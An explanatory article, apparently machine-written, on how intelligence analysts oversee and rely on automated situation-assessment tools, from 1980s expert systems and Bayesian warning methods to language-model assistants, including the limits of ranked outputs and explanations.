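# Human oversight of automated situation assessment: explanations, predictions and analysts' reliance on ranked outputs

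## What is automated situation assessment, and what is left to the analyst?

Automated situation assessment uses software to work out what is going on, and what it means, from many separate reports or sensor tracks. The software often also forecasts what will happen next. By the late 1970s researchers had proposed such programs for medicine, weather forecasting and military command. Machine-learning and language-model tools now do some of the same work. Doctors, forensic examiners and child-protection workers also use programs that score or rank possibilities for a person to judge.

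A typical user is the intelligence officer on a commander's staff, called the G2 in the US Army. Suppose this officer receives several hundred reports in a day from higher headquarters, neighbouring units, patrols and reconnaissance aircraft. They describe things like a column of tanks on a road, a supply dump closer to the front than it was last week, or a burst of radio traffic. The commander wants to know whether the enemy is preparing an attack. A program has ranked four possible enemy courses of action on the officer's screen, with a number beside each. Attack is at the top, followed by defend, delay and withdraw. The officer can work through the reports, read the screen, or do some of both, and has to sign an estimate by evening.

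Situation assessment predates the software that automates it. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research body, collects the official definitions. Indications and warning means detecting and reporting, in time, foreign developments that could threaten a country or its allies, such as a coming attack. An intelligence estimate is an appraisal of the courses open to an enemy and "the order of probability of their adoption". Military doctrine therefore already called for officers to produce a ranked list. Automation changes who does the ranking and how much of the evidence the officer has handled by the time the ranking appears.

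### The steps of an assessment

*Knowledge Requirements and Management in Expert Decision Support Systems* (Ben-Bassat and Freedy, 1983), a design study for the US Army, describes the officer's work as a cycle. As findings come in, the officer thinks of hypotheses that could explain them and revises how likely each one is. There are usually too many to pursue, so the officer picks a goal, such as ruling out one hypothesis or telling two apart, and gives priority to urgent threats, such as a possible attack within 24 hours. The officer then chooses a source of information by weighing what each could reveal against its cost and risk. An observer already in place costs little, while a reconnaissance aircraft costs more and may carry more risk.

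The officer must then sort new findings, including those that bear on no current hypothesis, because one of these may suggest the right answer. When combining findings, the officer should count two reports of the same event only once. Several weak findings can be stronger evidence together than each is alone. The cycle repeats until the picture is clear, until greater certainty would not be worth the effort, or until the enemy attacks and the officer has to judge on the available evidence. Finally, the officer combines the separate judgements into one estimate.

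A program could take over any of these steps. Ben-Bassat and Freedy point out that doctors go through the same cycle when they diagnose a patient. They had already built many of their ideas into a program for emergency medicine.

### Two schemes of levels

Two standard schemes divide the subject, one made for people and the other for machines. The scheme for people comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how pilots and other operators keep track of events. Endsley formally defined situation awareness in 1988 and gave it three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. She distinguishes situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process of reaching it. When a program carries out the assessment, it may display a correct result while nobody on the staff has situation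 awareness.

Engineers mostly use the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) model of data fusion, the combining of data from several sources to estimate the state of something. White's lexicon defines three of its levels. Level 1 fixes the position and identity of objects, level 2 works out the relationships among them and yields a situation assessment, and level 3 assesses the threat. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the JDL Model*, trace the later revisions, which added a level 0 for raw signals and widened level 3 from threats to courses of action and outcomes of any kind. The revisions also redefined level 4, originally for refining the fusion process, as the system's assessment of its own state, including how well its predictive models perform. Some of the group worked on the original model, and they don't treat it as authoritative.

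| Question about the tank column | Endsley's scheme | Data-fusion model |
|---|---|---|
| What is out there, and where? | Level 1, perception | Level 1, objects |
| What are these units doing together? | Level 2, comprehension | Level 2, situation assessment |
| What will they do next, and with what effect? | Level 3, projection | Level 3, threat or impact assessment |

Prediction therefore belongs to level 3 in both schemes, though the match is loose. Endsley's projection concerns only the future, while threat assessment in the 1991 lexicon also covers a hostile force's present lethality and intent. If an enemy commander plans an attack and calls it off the next day, "the enemy intends to attack" was true when stated, but "the enemy will attack by Thursday" was false. A line on a screen that reads "attack, 0.7" could refer to either the present intent or the future attack.

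Explanation is harder to place because the word has two uses. In the everyday sense, a hypothesis explains the reports, as a coming attack would account for the tanks and the supply dump. Explaining reports in this way is level 2 work in both schemes. In the study of human oversight, an explanation is whatever the system shows the analyst about why it produced an assessment, and neither scheme gives this a level of its own. It starts from a conclusion at level 2 or 3 and works back to the supporting objects and reports. The most literal form is a rule trace, which lists the rules and reports the program used. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, whether or not it sounds convincing.

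According to Steinberg and colleagues, data may flow between levels in any order, people may perform any of the functions, and machine-learning methods may infer a situation directly from measurements. They reject the idea, which the numbering suggests, that a program works through the levels one at a time and that each level can be inspected. If a program infers a situation directly and never produces the intermediate judgement "these are tanks, and they are in an assembly area", the analyst has no such judgement to check.

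### Expert systems, ranked lists and recommendations

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules that its builders took from human experts. A knowledge base stores the rules, and a separate component, the inference engine, selects the ones that apply. A well-known early example is MYCIN, a 1970s program for identifying bacterial infections.

In medicine, such programs could draw on data from large numbers of past patients, but there was no equivalent for war. Ben-Bassat and Freedy note that recent years had seen very few large battles, so there were no battle statistics to use, and that the number of officers with combat experience was falling. A military knowledge base would have to rely on experts' judgement of the opponent's doctrine. A precise-looking number on the analyst's screen may therefore be calculated from other officers' opinions.

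A ranked assessment lists possible explanations, threats or matches in order of the system's score. Ben-Bassat and Freedy give an example pattern for recognising an intention to attack. It has eight indicators from a field manual, including concentrated artillery positions, supply installations placed well forward and increased air reconnaissance. Each indicator has two probabilities, the probability of seeing it if the enemy intends to attack and the probability of seeing it otherwise. For the massing of mechanised forces, these are 0.8 and 0.3.

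Suppose the officer starts with all four courses of action equally likely, at 25% each, and then a reliable report of massed mechanised forces arrives. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the chance of attack becomes

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.3} \approx 0.47.$$

If attack has a 47% chance and the other three courses share the remainder about equally, attack heads the list by a wide margin, but the enemy is still slightly more likely to intend something else. Analysts can't see this from the ranking alone. They would also need the number, and it would have to be a probability, which many scores are not, and be calibrated, meaning that events given a 47% chance happen about 47% of the time.

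A ranking has two further limits that its scores do not reveal. It includes only the possibilities that somebody put into the program. It also implies that these possibilities are alternatives, which is often untrue. For example, an attack can use tanks and parachute troops together, but ranking tanks above parachute troops would suggest that the enemy must choose between them.

A map of reported tank positions displays facts and leaves the inference to the officer, whereas a ranked list presents conclusions the system has already inferred. A recommendation also proposes an action, such as sending an aircraft over a particular valley. These categories overlap. "Extensive artillery preparation" looks like a fact on a display, but in Ben-Bassat and Freedy's scheme it is a conclusion from several lower-level indicators. And although a ranked list proposes no action, its top line works much like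 a recommendation about what to believe. An officer with only a map can reach a judgement without contradicting anything, but with a list on the screen, the same judgement may mean overruling the system, and perhaps having to justify that to a superior.

### Who does what

The usual way to describe the division of labour between person and computer is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level one the person does everything. At levels two to four the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Above that the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards in fewer and fewer cases, until at level ten it acts without involving the person at all.

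In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, added that a single number is too coarse, since a system can automate four different things: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Situation assessment software typically automates much of the analysis and none of the final action, so it ranks low on the original scale, which describes control over actions. But an assessment has its effect when somebody reads it, and the officer has to read "attack" as the top line before being able to veto it.

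Ben-Bassat and Freedy wanted the division of work between user and program to be adjustable. In their design, the user may choose which aspects of the battlefield to examine and which facts to look for next, or may leave either choice to the program. The user may override any suggestion, and the program then continues its analyses based on the user's decision. At the user's request, it explains how it reached a conclusion or why it requested a particular piece of information. The program also warns a user who is about to misread the data or overlook an important alternative. They noted that to give such warnings, the program must be able to perform the whole assessment by itself at an expert's standard. They doubted that a machine alone, or perhaps a person alone, would do better than the two together, but they did not test this.

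Under this design, the program makes the central inference, but the analyst still has to turn a patrol's message into answers to the program's fixed questions about the number, type and location of the tanks. The analyst also has to notice when the true explanation is missing from the list, and decide when to stop collecting information and commit to a view. That decision depends on what the commander plans to do and how serious a mistake would be. Ben-Bassat and Freedy intended the program to draft the estimate, but the officer still signs it.

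In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a person must review or approve an output before anyone acts on it. This corresponds to level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. People sometimes use the same phrase for level six, a much weaker safeguard in which the action goes ahead unless the person objects. The arrangement gives a person a chance to stop the process, but it doesn't ensure that the person has the time, evidence or standing to do so, or has looked at anything except the output. Approval at the end also doesn't cover every earlier step. If the program's ranking determines where the reconnaissance aircraft fly, it has already shaped the evidence that the reviewer will see.

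### Trust and reliance

The value of the check depends on what the person does with the output. Trust and reliance are different, though people often treat the words as synonyms. In *Trust in Automation*, a widely cited review, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the final judgement follows the system's output. Trust matters most when nobody can fully understand the system. Lee and See argue that trust then guides reliance, because people cannot work out for themselves how far they should follow the machine.

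Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Lee and See instead use the terms misuse, which is relying on automation where its assumptions fail, and disuse, which is rejecting its capabilities. The two pairs of terms nearly coincide but can differ in a single case. An officer who follows a system with an excellent record when it happens to be wrong has over-relied on it by the first definition, but may have made a sensible choice with the information available. Lee and See also caution that reliance is often a matter of degree. The officer may adopt the ranking outright, shift an earlier opinion part of the way towards it, or use it only to decide which reports to read first.

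Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance: it is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. An officer who reads every report, finds the program's case persuasive and turns out to be wrong has over-relied on the program without showing automation bias. An officer who approves every output without checking shows the bias even when the output is correct. Automation bias can also lead to a missed attack, when the program gives no warning and the analyst has stopped looking for evidence.

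Trust affects reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An officer who thinks poorly of the program may still follow it because they have one hour to read four hundred reports, or because the rules require a written reason for every departure from the ranking. Another may overrule a program they think highly of because they have talked to the patrol that saw the tanks. Reliance also depends on the stakes. If missing an attack would be a disaster and a false alarm only a nuisance, an officer may pass on a warning from a system they hardly trust, but refuse to stand troops down because of an all-clear from one they trust a good deal. Sometimes an officer who appears to rely on the system reached the same conclusion from the reports before looking at the screen.

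## How does a system turn reports into a ranked assessment?

The warning programs of the 1980s are the easiest to follow from report to conclusion, because people wrote every step by hand. In *An Expert System for Indications & Warning Analysis*, Lenat, Clarkson and Kiremidjian (1983) describe one they built at ESL, a Californian defence company, with help from current and former warning analysts. Its user watches an imaginary country, Upper X, for signs of an attack on its neighbour, Lower X, and has to tell superiors where and when the attack will start and what evidence points to it.

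They chose an expert system for several reasons. Analysts already described their reasoning as rules of thumb, and they changed jobs so often that expertise was frequently missing where and when it was needed. Analysts also had to justify their predictions, and a program made of rules can list the rules it used.

### A warning program from 1983

The program has 60 rules and 170 other frames. A frame is a record with labelled slots, and the program keeps one for each type of report and each kind of object. The frames supply background knowledge. For example, a rule about tracked vehicles also fires on a report of tanks, because the frames list tanks as a kind of tracked vehicle.

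Incoming reports go onto a "blackboard", a shared store that every rule can read and add to. Its two axes are time, in days, and level of abstraction. The lowest level holds specific reports, such as 200 troops assembling in a certain area. The middle level holds indicators, such as ground forces massing at embarkation points all over Upper X. The top level holds general states, such as Upper X's forces being at full readiness.

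When a report arrives, the program posts it on the blackboard, and any rule whose conditions are now met adds its own entries. Those entries may trigger further rules. Once no more rules fire, the program reads the next report.

Lenat and colleagues print two of the rules. Under R1, if a barracks is suddenly empty, the program predicts a report within a day of troops moving by rail or road to a nearby staging area. It posts this predicted report one day later on the time axis, tagged as a prediction. Other rules infer earlier events. If troops are moving by rail, some barracks probably emptied a few days before, even if nobody reported it. These inferred events fill gaps in the intelligence, which misses a good deal, and can trigger rules that predict further into the future.

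R2 turns reports into an indicator. It fires if, within four days, the blackboard shows at least six reports of troops preparing to leave their usual base. At least five must be real reports, at least four must involve more than 500 troops accompanied by an air-defence system, and an indicator of civilian support and preparedness must already be active. The program then switches on the indicator "ground forces assembling" for at least six days and posts predicted troop movements for each of the next four days. At most one of the six required reports can be the program's own prediction. The tag stops the analyst from mistaking that prediction for a report, but it can still count as evidence for the indicator.

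The program estimates "when" from durations. The frame for each type of report records which larger process the event may belong to, how long it takes and which parts can run in parallel. For example, emptying a barracks is part of a troop movement, which is part of readying the ground forces, which is part of preparing to attack. By combining the durations, the program can calculate the earliest date Upper X could be fully ready.

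Unusually, each rule has two sets of conditions, one strong and one weak, and the program runs each set on a separate blackboard. If both runs reach the same high-level prediction at about the same time, the prediction doesn't depend much on where the experts set the thresholds. If only one run reaches it, the program lists the rules whose two versions disagreed and the facts that should be double-checked. These "information gaps" go to the people who plan intelligence collection. Small disagreements between the runs don't matter. In one typical example, the indicators for unusual activity at naval bases and airfields came on in a different order on the two blackboards, but both runs reached the same general state of air and naval readiness.

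Lenat and colleagues suggest that the best predictions should include everything on the strong blackboard and nothing that is missing from the weak one, but this isn't guaranteed. One rule's strong version requires six reports in six days and its weak version requires two reports in one day, so a steady one report a day would satisfy only the strong version. Some rules also switch indicators off, and weak conditions make those rules fire more easily too. The double run is therefore better understood as a sensitivity test than as a pair of firm bounds.

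To find out why an entry is on the blackboard, the analyst points at it with a mouse, and the screen lists the rules that led to it in stylised English. Pointing at one condition of a rule highlights the reports, predictions or indicators on the blackboard that satisfied it. The analyst can follow this rule trace from "full readiness" down to single reports.

Lenat and colleagues call the system little more than a prototype. Their conclusion gives the number of rules as 50 instead of 60. Professional analysts tried the system and commented on what the next version should do. There are no figures on how often its warnings were right, or on whether analysts did better with it than without it.

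The 1983 program builds one dated picture (or two, counting both runs) rather than ranking rival explanations. To rank anything, a system needs comparable numbers. Kiremidjian, Clarkson and Lenat proposed a battlefield version with such numbers in *Expert System for Tactical Indications and Warning (I&W) Analysis*. On a scale from 0 to 100, their example gives a certainty of 80 to aerial images, 50 to prisoners of war and 30 to refugees. Under one of their rules, the system concludes that the enemy is likely to use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons within 24 hours, with 50% probability if the enemy has not used them yet and 90% if it has. They suggested combining the numbers with "mathematical formulas or additional heuristics" but didn't settle on a method, and the meaning of a score depends heavily on that choice.

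### Patterns on a timeline

By the 1990s intelligence staffs had tools that produced a ranked list. *Situation Assessment and Prediction in Intelligence Domains* (Jesse and Kalita, 1997) describes a suite that several military commands and intelligence agencies had installed. According to the abstract, the suite combined timelines, maps and a database of past events with expert-system tools that predicted further events and explained their decisions in text and pictures. An earlier paper, *Applying AI Tools to Operational Space Environmental Analysis* (Krajnak, Jesse and Mucks, 1994), explains the mechanics of what seems to be the same system. The system's users worked on subjects such as foreign command networks, drug trafficking and terrorism.

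Analysts first lay out past cases on a timeline and look for events that regularly came before the activity they care about. They then draw the pattern on screen as a chain of events joined by time gaps and give each link a confidence number. Krajnak and colleagues tried the intelligence tool on solar forecasting. In their simplest example, any activity on the sun's disk or edge leads to a flare two to twelve hours later, with a confidence of 0.20. If the user narrows the first event to the more energetic kinds of activity, the confidence rises to 0.40.

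The program compares incoming events with every pattern the user has selected. It accepts imperfect matches but assigns them lower confidence. A wrong detail lowers confidence more than a missing one, and an event outside its time window also lowers it. The program can also skip a step that nobody observed and merge several partial reports into one event. The analyst then sees a list of assessments ranked by confidence and can select one to request a prediction or an explanation. For a prediction, the program lists the steps that have not happened yet and calculates their dates from the last step that has. The explanation shows the pattern with its matched steps filled in, next to a timeline of only the matching events, with a few paragraphs of text for analysts who have time to read them.

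A confidence of 0.6 in this list depends partly on how strongly the user believes in the pattern and partly on how closely the events fit it, so it isn't necessarily the probability that the activity is under way. The program matches each pattern separately, so "attack" and "exercise" could both score 0.6 on the evidence of the same emptied barracks. Krajnak and colleagues note that the system is not designed to draw conclusions from the absence of events, though in warning work, knowing that nobody has called up the reserves can be very informative.

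### Ranking by weight of evidence

Bayes' rule puts rival explanations on one scale. The CIA had been testing it for warning work since 1967, with computers doing only the arithmetic. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account by a CIA analyst who took part, gives the form they used:

$$R = P \times L$$

Here $P$ is the odds of one hypothesis against another before the latest report, and $R$ is the odds afterwards. $L$, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the report would be if the first hypothesis were true than if the second were. The analyst supplies only $L$. The machine stores $R$ and uses it as $P$ when the next report comes in. Zlotnick divided the work this way because, according to some psychologists, people judge a single piece of evidence better than they sum up many.

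Suppose an army has emptied several barracks near a border, and an analyst considers three explanations: an exercise, a routine rotation of troops, or preparation for an attack. Exercises are common and attacks are rare, so the starting probabilities are 70% for an exercise, 25% for a rotation and 5% for an attack. Three reports then arrive, and the analyst estimates how likely each one would be under each explanation.

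| | Exercise | Rotation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Likelihood of emptied barracks | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| *Probability after this report* | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Likelihood of fuel moved | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *Probability after this report* | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Likelihood of blood supplies moved forward | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| *Probability after this report* | 22% | 3% | 75% |

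To get the last line in one go, multiply each starting probability by its three likelihoods. This gives 0.0063 for exercise, 0.0008 for rotation and 0.0216 for attack. Then divide each by the total, so that they add up to one:

$$P(\text{attack}) = \frac{0.0216}{0.0063 + 0.0008 + 0.0216} \approx 0.75$$

A report's effect on the ranking depends only on how likely it is under one explanation compared with the others. The emptied barracks are 90% likely before an attack, but they barely change the ranking because armies also empty barracks for exercises and rotations. Moving blood supplies is twelve times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, and this one report moves attack from the bottom of the list to the top.

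The CIA also tried the method on a current question. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how six senior analysts estimated in 1969 the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China during September. Their first estimates ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a direct estimate and rated the week's events one by one, and a second estimate was calculated from those ratings using Bayes' rule. For five of the six, the calculated probability stayed below the direct one, and no attack came. This is weak evidence for the method, since any method that tended to give low probabilities of war would have looked good that month.

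Fisk was more impressed by the record the method left. Before the experiment, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, anyone could see from the record that one analyst had treated Soviet premier Kosygin's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

### When there are several open questions

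The border example has one question with three possible answers, but real situations involve several questions whose answers combine. Roy and Bergeron Guyard built a Canadian program to track these combinations, described in *Multiple Hypothesis Situation Analysis Support System Prototype* (2010). In their example, the frigate *Ville de Québec* is protecting a tanker when its radar picks up a contact, which may be a missile or a false alarm. A missile may be heading for the frigate, the tanker or another ship, and the frigate may respond by launching decoys, firing at the missile, turning or doing nothing. The analyst keeps six of the possible combinations. The program stores each one as a complete description of the situation and arranges them in a tree, with one question at each fork.

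The program treats the contents of the pictures only as labels, which Roy and Bergeron Guyard illustrate with nonsense words. Absurd combinations therefore stay in the tree unless the analyst rules them out, for example by stating that one answer requires another. A combination's score is the product of the probabilities along its branch. In one illustration, a branch scores $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ if the analyst treats the two questions as unrelated, but $0.8 \times 0.99 \approx 0.79$ if the analyst judges that the first answer makes the second 99% likely. The second judgement makes the branch the clear favourite, although the tree looks the same in both cases.

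Trees also show how much a ranking depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Suppose the border list split "attack" into four equally likely directions of advance. Each would get about 19%, so "exercise", at 22%, would rank first, although the probability of an attack would still be 75%.

Some hypotheses can be true at the same time. For example, an attack may use both tanks and parachute troops. *Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models* (Ben-Bassat, 2013), written in the 1980s, treats each such hypothesis as separately true or false, so their probabilities needn't add up to one.

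### What a rank hides

The ranking of attack, exercise and rotation is the same whether their probabilities are 75%, 22% and 3% or 36%, 34% and 30%. The ranking can also depend on one doubtful estimate. Suppose this army practises its medical services on exercises more often than the analyst assumed, so that moving blood supplies has a likelihood of 0.15 under "exercise" instead of 0.05. The order stays the same, but attack falls to 52% and exercise rises to 46%. If that likelihood is 0.2, exercise ranks first.

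Showing the percentages helps only if they are calibrated, and in warning work this is very hard to check. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes the CIA's later use of the method over three years, including on the chance of war between Israel and its neighbours. The calculations moved towards a firm answer earlier than the analysts' own judgement did, and went further. The analysts found this unsettling at first, though most said they later agreed. But none of the predicted hostilities occurred during the periods they studied, so nobody could tell whether the figures would have risen in time to warn of a real attack. Schweitzer concluded that the method's predictive value would remain unknown until hostilities did break out.

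The starting probabilities can greatly affect the result without the analyst noticing. Roy and Bergeron Guyard's prototype gives all the options equal probability unless the user changes the values. If the analyst in the border example entered the likelihoods but left the starting probabilities equal, attack would come out at 97% instead of 75%. An analyst can also count a prior belief twice. Zlotnick points out that an analyst who thinks the Soviet Union would never ship missiles to Cuba will also distrust refugees who say they have seen them. That belief then lowers the probability of the hypothesis through both the starting probability and the reduced weight given to the reports.

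Reports that share one source inflate the score if the system counts them separately. If two agencies pass on the same account of the blood supplies and the system counts it twice, the probability of attack rises from 75% to about 98%, although the second report adds no new information. In the experiment, Fisk tried to remove such overlaps when combining the analysts' lists of events. For example, if two analysts described the same diplomatic contact in different words, the combined list was meant to include it only once. Fisk notes that this was sometimes difficult.

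Other ways of combining evidence avoid this error but fail to count independent corroboration. *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues) describes a program, TIACRITIS, that uses words as scores; "likely", for example, means a probability between 0.55 and 0.75. The analyst judges how relevant and how believable each item of evidence is, and the program keeps the lower of the two scores. It then keeps the highest score among all the items in favour of a basic hypothesis. A second copy of a report therefore changes nothing, but neither does a second, independent witness. Ten separate items that each make a hypothesis "likely" still leave it at "likely", whereas under Bayes' rule they could make it nearly certain.

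The most serious omission may be a hypothesis that nobody listed. Schweitzer recalls the Prussian general von Moltke's remark that the enemy always has three courses open and usually takes the fourth. Suppose there has been an earthquake across the border and the army is going to help. Relief work needs troops, fuel and blood, so it might fit all three reports as well as an attack does. If the analyst had given relief a starting probability of 5%, taken from "exercise", attack and relief would now tie at 43% each. If relief is not listed, the calculation divides the full 100% among the other three hypotheses, which raises the probability of attack.

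A vague hypothesis causes a similar problem. Zlotnick describes a large country that threatens a small one and moves troops to the border. "No invasion" covers both "nothing will happen" and "heavy pressure short of war". After weeks of threats, the analyst takes it to mean heavy pressure. Troop movements are about as likely under heavy pressure as they are before an invasion, so $L$ is close to 1 and the most alarming report so far barely changes the odds.

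### Machine-learning and language-model tools

The CIA plans to put AI assistants into its analysts' software to draft judgements, test conclusions, sort data and flag trends for people to review, according to QOSHE's *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis* (2026), a short online commentary. The agency has already run hundreds of AI projects and produced at least one intelligence product with AI assistance. Its director, John Ratcliffe, has said that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach, according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026).

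One common kind of tool is a classifier. Engineers give it many past cases with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match those answers well. It then scores each category for a new case, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. Engineers don't write explicit thresholds, such as six reports in four days, and any thresholds the classifier has are spread across its internal numbers. Its scores can be well calibrated when new cases resemble the old ones. Classifiers are therefore much better suited to recognizing vehicles in images, where there are plenty of examples, than to predicting wars, where there are few.

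A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to follow instructions. In a common setup called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks out the reports that seem relevant to the analyst's question. The model receives those reports along with the question and writes its answer piece by piece. If the analyst asks for a ranked list with percentages, the model produces "attack, 75%" the same way it produces the rest of the answer. The figure may be a good estimate, but the model may not have calculated it. Some tools let the model write and run a small program that applies Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is then correct, but the starting probabilities and likelihoods are still the model's own estimates.

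In the 1983 program, every report went onto the blackboard, where any rule could use it. With retrieval, a report the search misses has no effect on the answer, and the analyst may never learn it existed. If the search misses the report about blood supplies, the model receives only the reports of emptied barracks and moved fuel, which most likely indicate an exercise.

A language model has no fixed list of hypotheses, so it may well suggest earthquake relief even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. This partly solves von Moltke's problem but creates another, because the model can produce plausible stories much faster than an analyst can check them. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal, warns that such models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. She adds that their assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give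 them too much weight.

Rules also give the same result every time, so two analysts who enter the same reports in the same order into the 1983 program get the same blackboard. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and its answer can change with the wording of the question, so two analysts with identical reports may get different rankings. Asking the question several times shows how stable the ranking is, much as the strong and weak runs did in 1983, but it doesn't identify the fact that the ranking depends on.

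The model also has no list of rules that an analyst could inspect. It can write out reasons for its ranking, but these are also generated text and may not describe what produced the ranking. Software around the model can at least log its work. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that finished intelligence reports have always left out the most important steps, such as the alternatives the analyst considered and the doubts about sources, and that AI tools could log all of them. Such a log could show which reports the search returned, which hypotheses appeared in earlier drafts and when the order changed. It would not contain a stated condition, like R2, that an analyst could read and disagree with.

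## Why do analysts need to know why an assessment was produced?

An analyst who reads "attack, 75%" can act on the figure without knowing where it came from. If such figures have usually been right, it isn't obvious why the analyst also needs an explanation. System builders, intelligence agencies and analysts have given several reasons for wanting one, some much stronger than others.

### Finding faults and gaining confidence

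Gadbois (1988), in *Alerting, Explanation, and Knowledge Acquisition for a Naval Threat Assessment Expert System*, describes a US Navy program for the officer on watch aboard a command ship, who must spot threats in a constant stream of data on ships and aircraft. The officer sets an alert by listing conditions. When ships or aircraft meet all of them, the program issues a warning and can show which data met each condition. Gadbois wanted these explanations to give the officer confidence in the program's conclusions, reveal the faulty reasoning or bad data behind wrong ones, and let experts and programmers check the program's knowledge.

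The clearest reason analysts need explanations is to find faults. One of Gadbois's example alerts goes off when two contacts of the same category, such as two surface ships, are within range to intercept and their closest point of approach is 200 nautical miles or less. If it gives a false alarm, an officer who sees only the warning knows that something has gone wrong but not what. The explanation may show that the database has the wrong maximum range for one ship, in which case somebody has to correct that entry. If every entry is right but both ships are friendly, the fault lies in the alert, which accepts any object, and better data won't help.

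Most of this repair work can wait until after the watch. But sometimes the analyst needs to trace conclusions immediately, for example to find out which ones depended on a report that a patrol has withdrawn. Gadbois's program kept a record of these dependencies, partly so that it could remove conclusions that had lost their support.

Experts can check the 1983 program's knowledge before anyone uses it. An experienced warning analyst can read its rule R2, which requires six reports of troops preparing to leave, and object that six is too many. A classifier has no such rule to read, so experts have to judge it mainly by testing its outputs. But several experts may read a rule and agree on a threshold that is wrong, especially in a field with few battles to learn from.

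Giving the officer confidence is a weaker reason, at least as Gadbois puts it. An explanation that made officers more confident in every conclusion, right or wrong, would do harm. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a paper on designing decision-support tools, cites research that links people's trust in AI to its transparency, but that link doesn't show the trust was deserved. A user's trust in a system can also depend on how other people deal with it, as in cases Dorton (2022) discusses in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

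Explanations should help analysts judge how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes a maritime project that aims to give intelligence analysts reasons that help them assess both a decision and the information behind it. Experiments can test whether explanations achieve this.

### Defending the judgement

Analysts also have to defend their conclusions to people who haven't seen the evidence. The US rules for doing so are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction prompted Congress in 2004 to require reviews of analytic reports, and the first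 version of the directive was issued in 2007.

The directive covers the reports that analysts write, whatever software they use. Suppose an analyst has only the program's output from the earlier border example: attack 75%, exercise 22%, rotation 3%. The table compares this output with the directive's main requirements.

| The report must cover | What the scores provide | What the analyst still needs |
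|---|---|---|
| Sources | Nothing | Which reports mattered most, and how credible they are |
| Uncertainty | A likelihood, if the scores are calibrated | The basis for it, and what would change it |
| Assumptions | Nothing | Which inputs are somebody's opinion, and what follows if they are wrong |
| Alternatives | Two other explanations, with scores | Why they are less likely, and what evidence would favour them |
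| Logic | Nothing | The steps from evidence to conclusion, including contrary evidence |
| Change | A different figure from last week's | The new report or reasoning that changed it |
| Accuracy | A figure to compare with later events | Nothing, once there are enough cases |

The directive also standardises the words for likelihood. A probability of 55% to 80% is "likely", so the analyst could report that an attack is likely. But if the estimate about blood supplies on exercises was too low, the probability drops to 52%, which is a "roughly even chance" (45% to 55%). Under the directive, the analyst should tell readers about an assumption that matters this much, but the analyst can't learn of it from the score alone.

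Likelihood is also different from confidence, which the directive uses to mean the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Three well-placed sources and one frightened refugee might both lead to a figure of 75%, but the analyst should have much more confidence in the figure from the three sources. To keep the two separate, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It doesn't define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University notes that agencies have used them inconsistently. A program's "confidence score" adds to the confusion because it may measure something else.

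The analyst could supply everything in the last column by reading the reports and building a separate argument. That would satisfy the directive but use up much of the time the program was meant to save. If the analyst instead starts from the score and looks for reports to support it, the finished argument may have little to do with how the program reached the score. The reader would see a well-sourced case for an attack and might not realise that the analyst had started from the conclusion.

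Some researchers hoped that programs could supply the material. In *Introspective Self-Explanations for Report Generation in Intelligence Analysis*, Goel, Morse and colleagues compare the 2007 version of the directive with the output of STAB, a threat-assessment program that matches events to stock stories. A broken window, for instance, fits both "robbing a store" and "vandalism". If money is later reported missing, STAB drops vandalism and accepts robbery. It records every competing story, with the evidence for and against each. An analyst who saw only "robbery" wouldn't know that the choice depended on the report about the money, or that vandalism should be reconsidered if that report proved false.

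Goel and colleagues planned a second component, Meta-STAB, to explain which steps the program took, what each step was for and why it rejected the alternatives. They suggested that these explanations could supply much of an analyst's report. This only partly matches the directive, though, because STAB's confidence value measures how much of a story the reported events fill in, so a story built from poor sources could score as high as one built from good ones. The researchers also extracted the events from news articles by hand, so people had already done some of the interpretation before the program started.

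### What analysts and officials say they need

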